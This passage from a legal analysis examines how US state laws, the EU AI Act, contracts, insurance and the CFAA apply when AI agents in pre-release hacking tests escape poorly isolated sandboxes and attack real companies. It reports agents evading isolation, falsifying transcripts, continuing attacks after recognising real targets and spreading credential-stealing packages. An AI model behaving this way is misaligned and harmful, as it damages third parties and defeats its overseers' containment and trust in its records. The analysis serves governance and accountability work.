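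Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less. The state might not learn that an agent had taken over a package store unless the company treated this as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

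Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Making a model available to another company mainly for evaluation is not deployment under SB 53, so Anthropic could let Irregular test a model with its classifiers off without publishing a report at that stage. When a large developer later releases the model, its report must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it need not describe the test network.

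An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement.

The law gives outsiders little recourse or information. A member of the public can report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have filed a report if it believed the breach qualified. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which does not compensate the victim. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised annual summary. Irregular's customers would have needed a warning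 that they were exposed to the same failure, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the state has no authority to share a report with other developers in that position.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the general approach. They argue that companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state should trust them to design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence and have public bodies verify it. They acknowledge that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. For test environments, the law relies heavily on trust and provides few means of verification, because officials cannot tell from a quarterly summary whether a sandbox has an open connection.

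SB 53 could give some federal guidance legal force. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow those standards, and if it does, failing to meet them violates California law. The US agencies' Key Practices seem unlikely to qualify because much of the reporting they recommend is voluntary, but a stricter successor might.

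### New York and Illinois adopt the same definition

The three state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The template includes the four-part definition of "critical safety incident" and the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception, so another breach like Hugging Face's would raise the same difficulties in all three states.

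New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Pozza and colleagues call this deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days.

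OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. If the breach had qualified for reporting and all three laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it in New York and Illinois, and until 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, so a shorter deadline would have changed little.

The rule-making power in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more promising. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including information after a critical safety incident. The office might use this power to ask developers about their test environments. Whether it could expand the definition of a critical safety incident is less clear, because the statute sets that definition. The act also requires a developer's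 framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which might give the office grounds to object to a vague paragraph about oversight.

Another provision of the RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for an alleged harm. Anthropic could use it to make that argument about Irregular, but the Act would not bind Irregular merely because it ran the test. The provision does not appear to excuse a developer from its own duty to report.

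Unreleased models may fall outside the geographical scope of state frontier AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the company is based, but an unreleased model has no such users. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a developer that tested a model only outside New York could argue that the law did not apply. The state could reply that a model that broke into a server in New York was operating there.

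Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028.

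The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and may not make payment depend on the result. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

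The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. If the framework includes a procedure for isolating tests, the auditor can ask for evidence that staff followed it. If the framework does not mention test environments, a developer could pass without anyone examining a sandbox. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not decide whether the developer was right to leave an incident unreported.

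However, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including which senior staff are responsible for how employees and contractors carry them out. Such an assessment could have exposed the problem between Anthropic and Irregular before any model was tested. For example, the auditor could have asked which Anthropic manager had confirmed that the contractor's network was offline, and found out if nobody had.

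Both states allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and outsiders cannot sue under either act.

California's governor also signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors. Neither of these early versions set a technical requirement for containment. Legislators often rewrite bills before passing them, so the enacted laws may impose different duties.

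### The EU requires tests that it also excludes

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. A company that puts a model on the EU market is a "provider" under the Act. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

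Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. Read on its own, this appears to exempt a typical pre-release hacking test entirely. The company running the test must still comply with other EU law.

The exclusion has an exception for testing "in real world conditions". An injured outsider might argue that the exception applies to a test with a live internet connection, such as AISI's or Irregular's. That argument is difficult because the Act defines such testing as testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data on whether the system complies with the Act. A hacking exercise against a fictional company has a different aim, even if the model ends up attacking a real company.

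Article 55 pulls in the other direction. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it behave badly;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model;
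- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

The Act's preamble calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market. A provider therefore has to run tests that Article 2(8) seems to exclude from the Act's scope.

Lawyers can reconcile Articles 2(8) and 55 of the Act in at least two ways, and only the EU courts can settle which is correct. On a narrow reading, the Act starts to apply when the model is launched, and the provider must then be able to show that it tested the model properly. The Commission could examine the results but could not regulate how the tests were contained. On a wider reading, which the Institute for Law & AI says some authors favour, a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the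 Act cannot be enforced until launch. The developer would therefore have to manage the risks created by its own tests. The narrow reading is closer to the words of Article 2(8), while the wider one gives more effect to the reference to development in Article 55.

The timing of the Hugging Face breach happens to avoid some of this difficulty. OpenAI says the internal model mainly responsible was "not intended for public release", so it is hard to fit within either reading. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. From then on, OpenAI was testing a released model, so Article 2(8) would no longer apply to Sol if the release included the EU.

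The Institute for Law & AI considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger for OpenAI's report. It argues that once Sol brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI also had to tell the AI Office about the internal model, because a report that omitted the main attacker would hardly contain the relevant information. That argument seems right, but it would not have applied if OpenAI had tested only the internal model. A developer could argue that the Act does not cover incidents like the one in which Anthropic's internal research model attacked a company from Irregular's network.

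### Is an attack by a model a "serious incident"?

Even when the Act covers a model, its provider has to report only serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning finished products set up for particular uses, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

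- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face case. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did no known physical damage. The state laws expressly include intangible property, but this makes little difference because the damage must exceed $1 billion.

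The Commission has tried to close this gap in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models by treating "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Its examples include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

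The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Providers can voluntarily sign it and use it to demonstrate compliance, and OpenAI has signed. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory reports a serious cybersecurity breach if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the breach. The initial report is due within five days of the signatory learning of its model's involvement, which would have been 25 July for OpenAI. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, so it had not made this commitment when its model broke into a company from Irregular's network.

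The Institute for Law & AI interprets a breach "related to the model" to include one that the model carries out, such as by exfiltrating itself. A provider could object that the phrase means only an attack on the model, such as a theft of its weights. The Institute's is the better interpretation because the Code lists cyber offences committed by models among the systemic risks that providers must address, and especially because the reporting duty exists to tell the AI Office about risks it would otherwise miss. However, these documents are non-binding, and a court might prefer the narrower definition in the Act.

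Neither document makes clear how serious a breach must be. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the Hugging Face breach was serious because of the number of agents, their success in evading isolation and the falsified transcripts. Google's breaches, in which Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real, would be harder to classify.

OpenAI's reporting suggests that the boundary is uncertain in practice. The company did not report the May incident at RubyGems to the AI Office, although OpenAI's agents had flooded that registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. The legal uncertainty may partly explain this, but it also lets a provider choose the interpretation that requires less disclosure.

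The Institute for Law & AI argues that the reduced safeguards did not exempt the Hugging Face tests from the reporting duty. The Act requires adversarial testing, and the Code calls for results from a "fully elicited" model, one that evaluators have pushed to show everything it can do. EU regulators therefore expect developers to run the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI.

### Voluntary federal measures and an open inquiry

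The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, the order directs agencies to establish a classified process for benchmarking certain frontier models and creates a framework for developers to give the government early access. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or government approval before a release. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets no computing threshold for the models it covers and leaves that decision to the director of the NSA. The order also contains an instruction on prosecutions, which concerns computer-misuse law.

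The benchmarking process could increase the need for secure test environments, because the government would run its own evaluations. ComplexDiscovery's account does not indicate that private operators would have to meet a containment standard.

On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Irregular did not sign it. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with broad access might examine a company's sandboxes, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

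The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, may have more power over sandboxes than the order or the accord. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but investigators could still examine the breach.

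The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. This power applies regardless of how much computing a company used to train a model or whether it has released the model, and it can extend to contractors. A company that falsely advertised its test environment as isolated might be engaging in deception. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers, and most of the known victims are companies. An FTC inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law.

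Britain has no frontier AI statute. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 did not list a frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation. The AI Security Institute's test environments are subject to general law and to the procedures it adopted after July.

### Whether the laws bind a contractor

An outside evaluator may control the network on which a model causes harm, but the frontier AI laws mostly regulate the company that made the model.

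| Measure | Legal force | Does the Hugging Face breach fit its reporting rule? | Does it bind a contracted evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Arguably, but only as deception | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same definition as California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same definition as California | No, but audits examine who oversees contractors' work |
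| EU AI Act | Duties on model providers since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Probably, on the Commission's interpretation | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for providers that sign | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Binds federal agencies, voluntary for developers | No known reporting duty for companies | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary since 29 September 2026 | No enforceable duty | No |
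| FTC inquiry | Investigation under existing law | No general duty to report | Potentially, for unfair or deceptive conduct |

The state laws would cover an evaluator if it trained a frontier model itself, and the EU duties would apply if it put a general-purpose model on the market. Irregular is not known to have done either. Much the same is true of a public institute such as AISI, and New York and Illinois also exclude government bodies from their definition of a "person".

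If an independent test of an open-weight model, like Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3, led to an attack on a real company, the state laws would not require the tester to tell anyone. The model's developer might have to report the attack if the developer qualified as a frontier developer and the attack as a critical safety incident, but the developer could easily be unaware of the attack.

The same difficulty can arise when a developer hires the evaluator. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start when it knows enough to recognise one. If a contractor finds an intrusion in its logs in May and tells the developer in July, the developer's deadline would ordinarily start in July, and the contractor would not have violated any of the three state laws by waiting. A developer that wants to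 hear within a day has to require that in its contract with the evaluator.

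## Contracts and insurance for evaluations

The frontier AI laws do not bind contracted evaluators, so a developer that wants enforceable rules for a contractor's sandbox has to put them in a contract. Security companies' penetration testing agreements are one model. They set detailed limits on the tester but usually set no requirements for the tester's own equipment.

### What a penetration-test contract leaves out

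The client and the tester normally agree on the targets, the systems that are off limits and the credentials the tester may use. They set stop conditions, events that require the tester to halt. They also agree on when the tester must notify the client, for example after finding production data, and how long the tester keeps the evidence. NIST's security-testing guide, SP 800-115, has included a voluntary template for such rules since 2008.

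SC Media argued in an October 2026 commentary that the parties can get all of this right and still have the wrong environment. In Irregular's malicious-employee scenario, the target was a fictional company at internal addresses. A contract listing that company and those addresses would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the machines were online. Stop conditions can also fail, because someone has to recognise that one applies. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that it was inside a real company and kept going.

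A penetration-test client usually owns the target and can consent to the attack. In an AI evaluation, the client supplies the attacking model and the evaluator owns the target. Their agreement can authorise attacks on the simulated network, but not on a stranger's server that the model finds online, because neither party can consent on the stranger's behalf.

The developer could ask the evaluator to promise that the environment is isolated. SC Media says such a promise cannot replace evidence, because evidence is needed most when the promise is false.

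### Three clauses for shared infrastructure

SC Media proposes three additions to evaluation contracts. They are one commentator's suggestions and have no official standing.

- **A dated record of every run.** The evaluator records the harness version, the network policy actually in effect, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether the customer shared the environment with others. The record also identifies the evidence the evaluator has kept.
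- **Notice of infrastructure defects.** The evaluator notifies every customer whose runs passed through a materially defective configuration or shared service, even if the defect came to light during another customer's test.
- **A right to have past runs mapped.** After such a defect, a customer can ask which of its earlier runs used the faulty configuration, and the evaluator must answer.

Most existing notification clauses cover only the customer's own engagement. They apply if someone accessed the customer's data, exposed its password or took an unauthorised action in its test. An evaluator that found an open connection during one customer's test could satisfy such a clause by telling only that customer.

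The parties could instead base the duty to notify on the US agencies' definition of a control incident, or on their broader definition of a near-miss. But both require a judgement about the agent's behaviour, including whether anyone instructed it. SC Media's trigger is easier to apply, because an open connection is a defect whether or not a model has used it.

Under the SC Media proposal, the evaluator would presumably decide first whether a defect is "material", and it has a commercial reason to say no. The proposal also sets no deadline for notice and no minimum period for keeping records. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so if a contract had let the evaluator delete records after 90 days, they could have been gone by then.

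### A defect in one customer's test affects another's

Suppose an evaluator tests models for two developers, A and B, on the same platform.

1. On 2 April, an engineer changes a rule on a shared network gateway and accidentally opens a route to the internet.
2. On 14 April, the evaluator runs 3,000 simulations for B and tells B's model that it is offline.
3. On 14 July, during A's test, a member of staff sees a model load a public web page. The evaluator closes the route that day.

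An ordinary clause requires the evaluator to tell A but not B, because the evaluator knows of no unauthorised action in B's test and no exposure of B's data. B may already have released its model, relying on the April results.

Under SC Media's clauses, the evaluator must notify B as well. It searches its run records for the faulty gateway rule and finds that 1,200 of B's 3,000 runs used it, while the rest went through a different gateway. It gives B the run numbers and dates, the control that failed, any outside traffic it has found and a list of the evidence still missing. The traffic logs then show that five of the 1,200 runs contacted outside addresses and that one of them broke into a real company's server.

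B can now recheck its results, and B or the evaluator can warn the company. By this time 91 days have passed, so if the company keeps its logs for 90 days, it has already begun to lose the records of the attack. The clauses save time only after someone finds the defect.

Something similar happened at Irregular over several months. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates Meta's incident to early July and reports that Meta now says its model changed a website's database, which Meta had not confirmed in August. Anthropic's own search in July missed its January run. A reliable configuration record from Irregular might have led Anthropic to that run at the time.

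### Dividing the loss between developer and evaluator

Contracts often divide losses between the developer and the evaluator through a warranty, an indemnity and a liability cap. A warranty is a promise that something is true. For example, the evaluator might promise that the test network has no route to the internet. If that is false, the developer can usually claim for breach without proving that the evaluator was careless. An indemnity covers claims that other people bring, subject to its wording. A cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses, which might include the cost of a delayed model release.

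If an evaluator indemnifies a developer, the developer recovers

R = min(L, C, A)

where L is the loss that the indemnity covers, C is the cap and A is the amount the evaluator can actually pay, including from insurance. Imagine that an outsider wins $5 million from the developer and the cap is $1 million. The developer recovers $1 million and bears the other $4 million. If the indemnity has no cap but the evaluator can raise only $3 million, the developer still bears $2 million.

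An evaluator could also reasonably ask the developer to indemnify it against harm the model does, because the developer switched off the classifiers and knows the model better. A small evaluator may not be able to get that promise, given the lopsided power dynamic that NPR describes between evaluators and AI companies.

Irregular is small compared with its customers. Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) reports that it has 50 employees and has raised $80 million, some of which it has presumably spent. An unlimited indemnity from Irregular might cover a modest claim, but it would be worth much less after an attack that damaged hundreds of companies.

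The Irregular incidents also show why the wording of a warranty matters. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its evaluator. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", which more clearly places the fault with the contractor. If Irregular had warranted an offline network, the open connection would have breached that warranty however the misunderstanding arose. If the contract had left the two companies to settle internet access test by test, perhaps neither would have broken a promise.

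Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has also cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator could argue that the developer's deadline contributed to the loss, although the developer would answer that the evaluator accepted the deadline. A contract could prevent this dispute by requiring a successful network check before the run starts, even if that delays the release.

Liability caps and indemnities in a contract between a developer and an evaluator do not limit what an outsider can claim. If a court orders the evaluator to pay an injured company $5 million, a $1 million cap in the evaluator's contract does not reduce the judgment, because the company never agreed to the cap. An indemnity from the developer might help the company indirectly if the evaluator could not otherwise pay. The developer and evaluator could also give outsiders an express right to enforce part of the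 contract. English law has allowed this since 1999, but commercial contracts routinely exclude it.

### What the public knows about the real agreements

Neither Irregular nor its customers have published their contract terms. ComplexDiscovery notes that public reporting does not show how they allocated responsibility, and that any finding of liability would depend partly on those terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Irregular promised an offline environment or is owed an indemnity.

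The terms that evaluators disclose tend to concern access and publication. For example, METR said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. Readers need that information to judge METR's independence, but it does not show who would pay if a test went wrong. The AEF-1 checklist, which is also public, does not allocate losses either.

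OpenAI's planned review of outside testing covers scope, isolation, internet access, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions, and clearer procedures for notification and escalation. Apart from isolation, these items make up most of a penetration-test contract. OpenAI has not said which of them its earlier agreements lacked.

Anthropic's new requirements for outside testers, such as hardened sandboxes without internet access, are specific and would be easy to write into a contract as warranties. If the contract also let the developer suspend testing when the evaluator breached a warranty, the developer could act before anyone was harmed. That might be more useful than an indemnity, which pays only after the harm.

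### What Irregular says it changed

Irregular reported in August that it had disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the relevant logs and made sure the affected parties were told. OpenAI says Irregular also added safeguards to the environment. Lahav said on 3 November that Irregular had corrected the configuration the same day. The known breaches happened between January and early July, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault.

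Other measures were still under way or only planned in August.

| Measure | Status in Irregular's account | What a customer could ask for in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| More human review of what models do in tests | Under way | The share of runs that people review, and how soon |
| An internal team to challenge assumptions about containment | Under way | The team's findings on the customer's environment |
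| Clearer documentation of each test's set-up | Planned with customers | A signed record before each run |
| A framework for sharing transcripts and other evidence | Proposed | A deadline for handing over evidence |
| Fresh checks of each scenario before every run | Described as needed | No run without a recorded pass |
| A white paper on safe evaluation | Planned, with no publication date as of 3 November | Adoption of its technical rules once Irregular publishes them |

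Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who questioned Irregular's explanation of the name clash, also objected in The Record that the company gave no dates, named no one responsible and set out no criteria for checking its improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", he said. That is a fair criticism of most of the plans. Irregular did say whether it had notified the affected third parties, contrary to The Record's report, but it gave no dates or details.

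Irregular's documentation and evidence-sharing plans overlap with SC Media's first two clauses. The company has not publicly promised anything like the third, which gives customers the right to have their past runs mapped. It can drop any of these plans unless a contract commits it to them.

Customers have leverage over Irregular, but so far they may not have used it to punish the company for a failed sandbox. Its chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he spoke before Google disclosed its breaches.

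### The safe harbour for researchers

Evaluators also face legal risk from the developers whose models they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) warned that AI companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and others feared lawsuits. The paper argued that these risks deterred people from investigating sensitive flaws or publishing what they found.

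"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith research that followed its vulnerability disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify, or offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

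The proposal covers publicly released systems and explicitly excludes testing before release. A contractor like Irregular needs it less, because the developer has invited the contractor to attack or use the model. A researcher who tests a released model without an invitation could benefit a great deal.

Adoption of safe harbours has been partial and voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard AI research safe harbour that companies can adopt to protect good-faith testing of AI systems they own or control. US law has changed less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to grant researchers a copyright exemption for bypassing access controls to study the trustworthiness of generative AI.

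A safe harbour of this kind protects the tester from claims by the developer, but not from claims by third parties, such as the companies that models attacked in 2026. OpenAI could promise not to sue a researcher for testing its model, but it could not waive the claims of a company that the model had hacked. Longpre and colleagues also adopt a definition of good faith that requires researchers to design their work to avoid harming the public. An evaluator that never checked whether its network was offline might struggle to meet that condition, even in a dispute with the developer.

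### Would an insurer pay?

Insurance could provide money to back an evaluator's promises and to compensate outsiders whom the evaluator could not afford to pay. Neither Irregular's August account nor OpenAI's post on outside testing mentions insurance. Whether a policy covers a test that goes wrong depends on its wording, and the main types of business policy were not written for this situation.

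**Professional indemnity insurance** covers claims that a firm performed its services negligently, so it is the closest match for an evaluator that misconfigured a network. The policy has to describe the insured services broadly enough to include running autonomous hacking agents. Some policies exclude liability that the firm accepted by contract and would not otherwise have had. An evaluator could therefore be insured against an ordinary negligence claim but not for a broad indemnity it gave a developer.

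**Cyber insurance** mainly covers breaches of the policyholder's own systems. After a failed test, the easiest claim may therefore be the victim's on its own policy. The victim's insurer might then try to recover the money from the developer or evaluator. Many cyber policies also cover claims against a policyholder whose compromised computers spread malicious code to others. OpenAI's case fits that description better than Irregular's, because OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's own network before they attacked Hugging Face.

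Some insurers have extended cyber cover to AI. In 2024 the insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement, an addition to the standard policy, that covers security failures caused by AI. The endorsement would probably help most when an AI system breaches the policyholder's security. An insurer could still dispute a claim from an evaluator that had deliberately given an agent hacking tools and internet access, as AISI did.

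**General liability insurance** is less promising. The standard US form covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data, so it would not ordinarily cover a corrupted database. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, has also issued optional exclusions for injury or damage arising from generative AI, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for claims based on the use, deployment or development of AI. It was written for several types of liability policy, including professional liability. If a company only tests AI models, a professional policy with that exclusion would cover almost none of its work.

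New AI insurance policies fill some of these gaps, but they mostly concern products in ordinary use. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot starts giving customers wrong answers. This cover is a poor fit for dangerous-capability evaluations because nobody yet knows what to expect of the model, and a model that hacks the wrong company may cause losses while performing very well.

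Professional and cyber liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, so the relevant policy may be the one in place when the victim makes a claim rather than when the model attacked. The evaluator normally has to tell its insurer promptly about circumstances that could lead to a claim, and disclose known problems when it renews. It may struggle to do either if it can't tell which past runs used a faulty network. The run records that SC Media proposes would also help with this.

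A shared defect can also produce several claims at once. Many policies treat claims with a common cause as a single claim, which affects both the deductible (the part of the loss that the policyholder bears) and the insurer's maximum payment. Suppose a policy has a deductible of $250,000 per claim, a limit of $5 million per claim and a total limit of $10 million, and three outsiders each win $3 million. The insurer would pay $8.25 million after three deductibles if these were separate claims, but at most $5 million if they counted as one.

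- If these are separate claims, the insurer pays 3 × ($3 million − $250,000) = $8.25 million.
- If they are one claim, the insurer pays its $5 million limit, and the evaluator has to find the other $4 million.

An insurer that accepted Irregular's view of its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue could therefore pay less.

Insurers could in principle improve sandboxes by refusing to cover evaluators that do not test their networks before each run. But to set a sensible premium, they need to know how often tests fail and how much the failures cost, and the published incident counts are a poor basis for estimating either. An evaluator that finds the premium or the checks too expensive can go uninsured unless the law requires insurance.

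## Computer-misuse law when nobody ordered the intrusion

Computer-misuse laws make it an offence for anyone to break into someone else's computer, so they cover a contractor such as Irregular or a public institute such as AISI as well as the developers. But legislators wrote them for people who intend to break in. In 2026 the test operators intended their models to attack simulated targets, but the models attacked real ones.

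### What the US statute prohibits

The main US computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Congress passed the first version in 1984, and the amended Act, which is still in force, imposes both criminal and civil liability.

Only a "person" can commit the offences. The definition of "person" includes companies and governmental entities but does not mention software. The target must be a "protected computer", which covers almost any machine connected to the internet, including many outside the United States. For most of the offences, the person must also access the computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have.

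Courts have interpreted that last element narrowly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes two leading cases. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with permission to use a computer exceed that permission if they enter off-limits areas, such as restricted files, but not if they misuse information they are allowed to see. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation.

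Four offences come closest to a failed test.

| Provision | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting code or commands that cause damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 10 years if a listed harm results and nobody is seriously hurt |
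| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer and causing damage | Intentional access and reckless damage | 5 years if a listed harm results |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer and causing damage and loss | Intentional access, with no mental state required for the harm | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more computers in a year. A convicted company would pay a fine.

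"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the theft of Hugging Face's private code is not obviously damage. It is clearly "obtaining information", so (a)(2) fits that part of the attack better than the reckless-damage offence does. The agents also ran their own code on Hugging Face's machines and took administrative control, which a court could well treat as damage.

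### The civil claim and its threshold

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. After a failed test, the victim would usually have to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost while a service was down. Three engineers each spending 20 hours on the response at $100 an hour would cost $6,000. A company could therefore meet the threshold even if the model did no lasting harm, which Google says was the case in the Gemini breaches.

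Damage to ten or more computers can support a felony charge but is not by itself grounds for a civil suit. Claude Mythos 5's booby-trapped package ran on 15 real systems, but their owners could not have sued on that number alone.

A claimant relying on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic losses. Claimants must sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until at least July 2028. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, according to The Indian Express.

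The larger obstacle is that the claimant must prove a violation, including the same mental state as in a criminal trial, though to a lower standard of proof. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, and a claim that OpenAI built its sandbox carelessly would come close to that. The bar applies only to claims under the Act, so it does not prevent an ordinary negligence suit.

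### Whose access was it?

The closest appeal ruling on AI agents comes from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can navigate websites for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not authorised to use its store, then sued in November 2025. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August.

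The ruling depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court confined its holding to these facts and left tort claims open. Yona reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case.

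In a failed test, there is no shopper to whom a court could attribute the access. The natural candidate is OpenAI, which set the task, ran the model and operated the machines from which the attack began. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might decide differently if an agent connected directly to someone else's servers.

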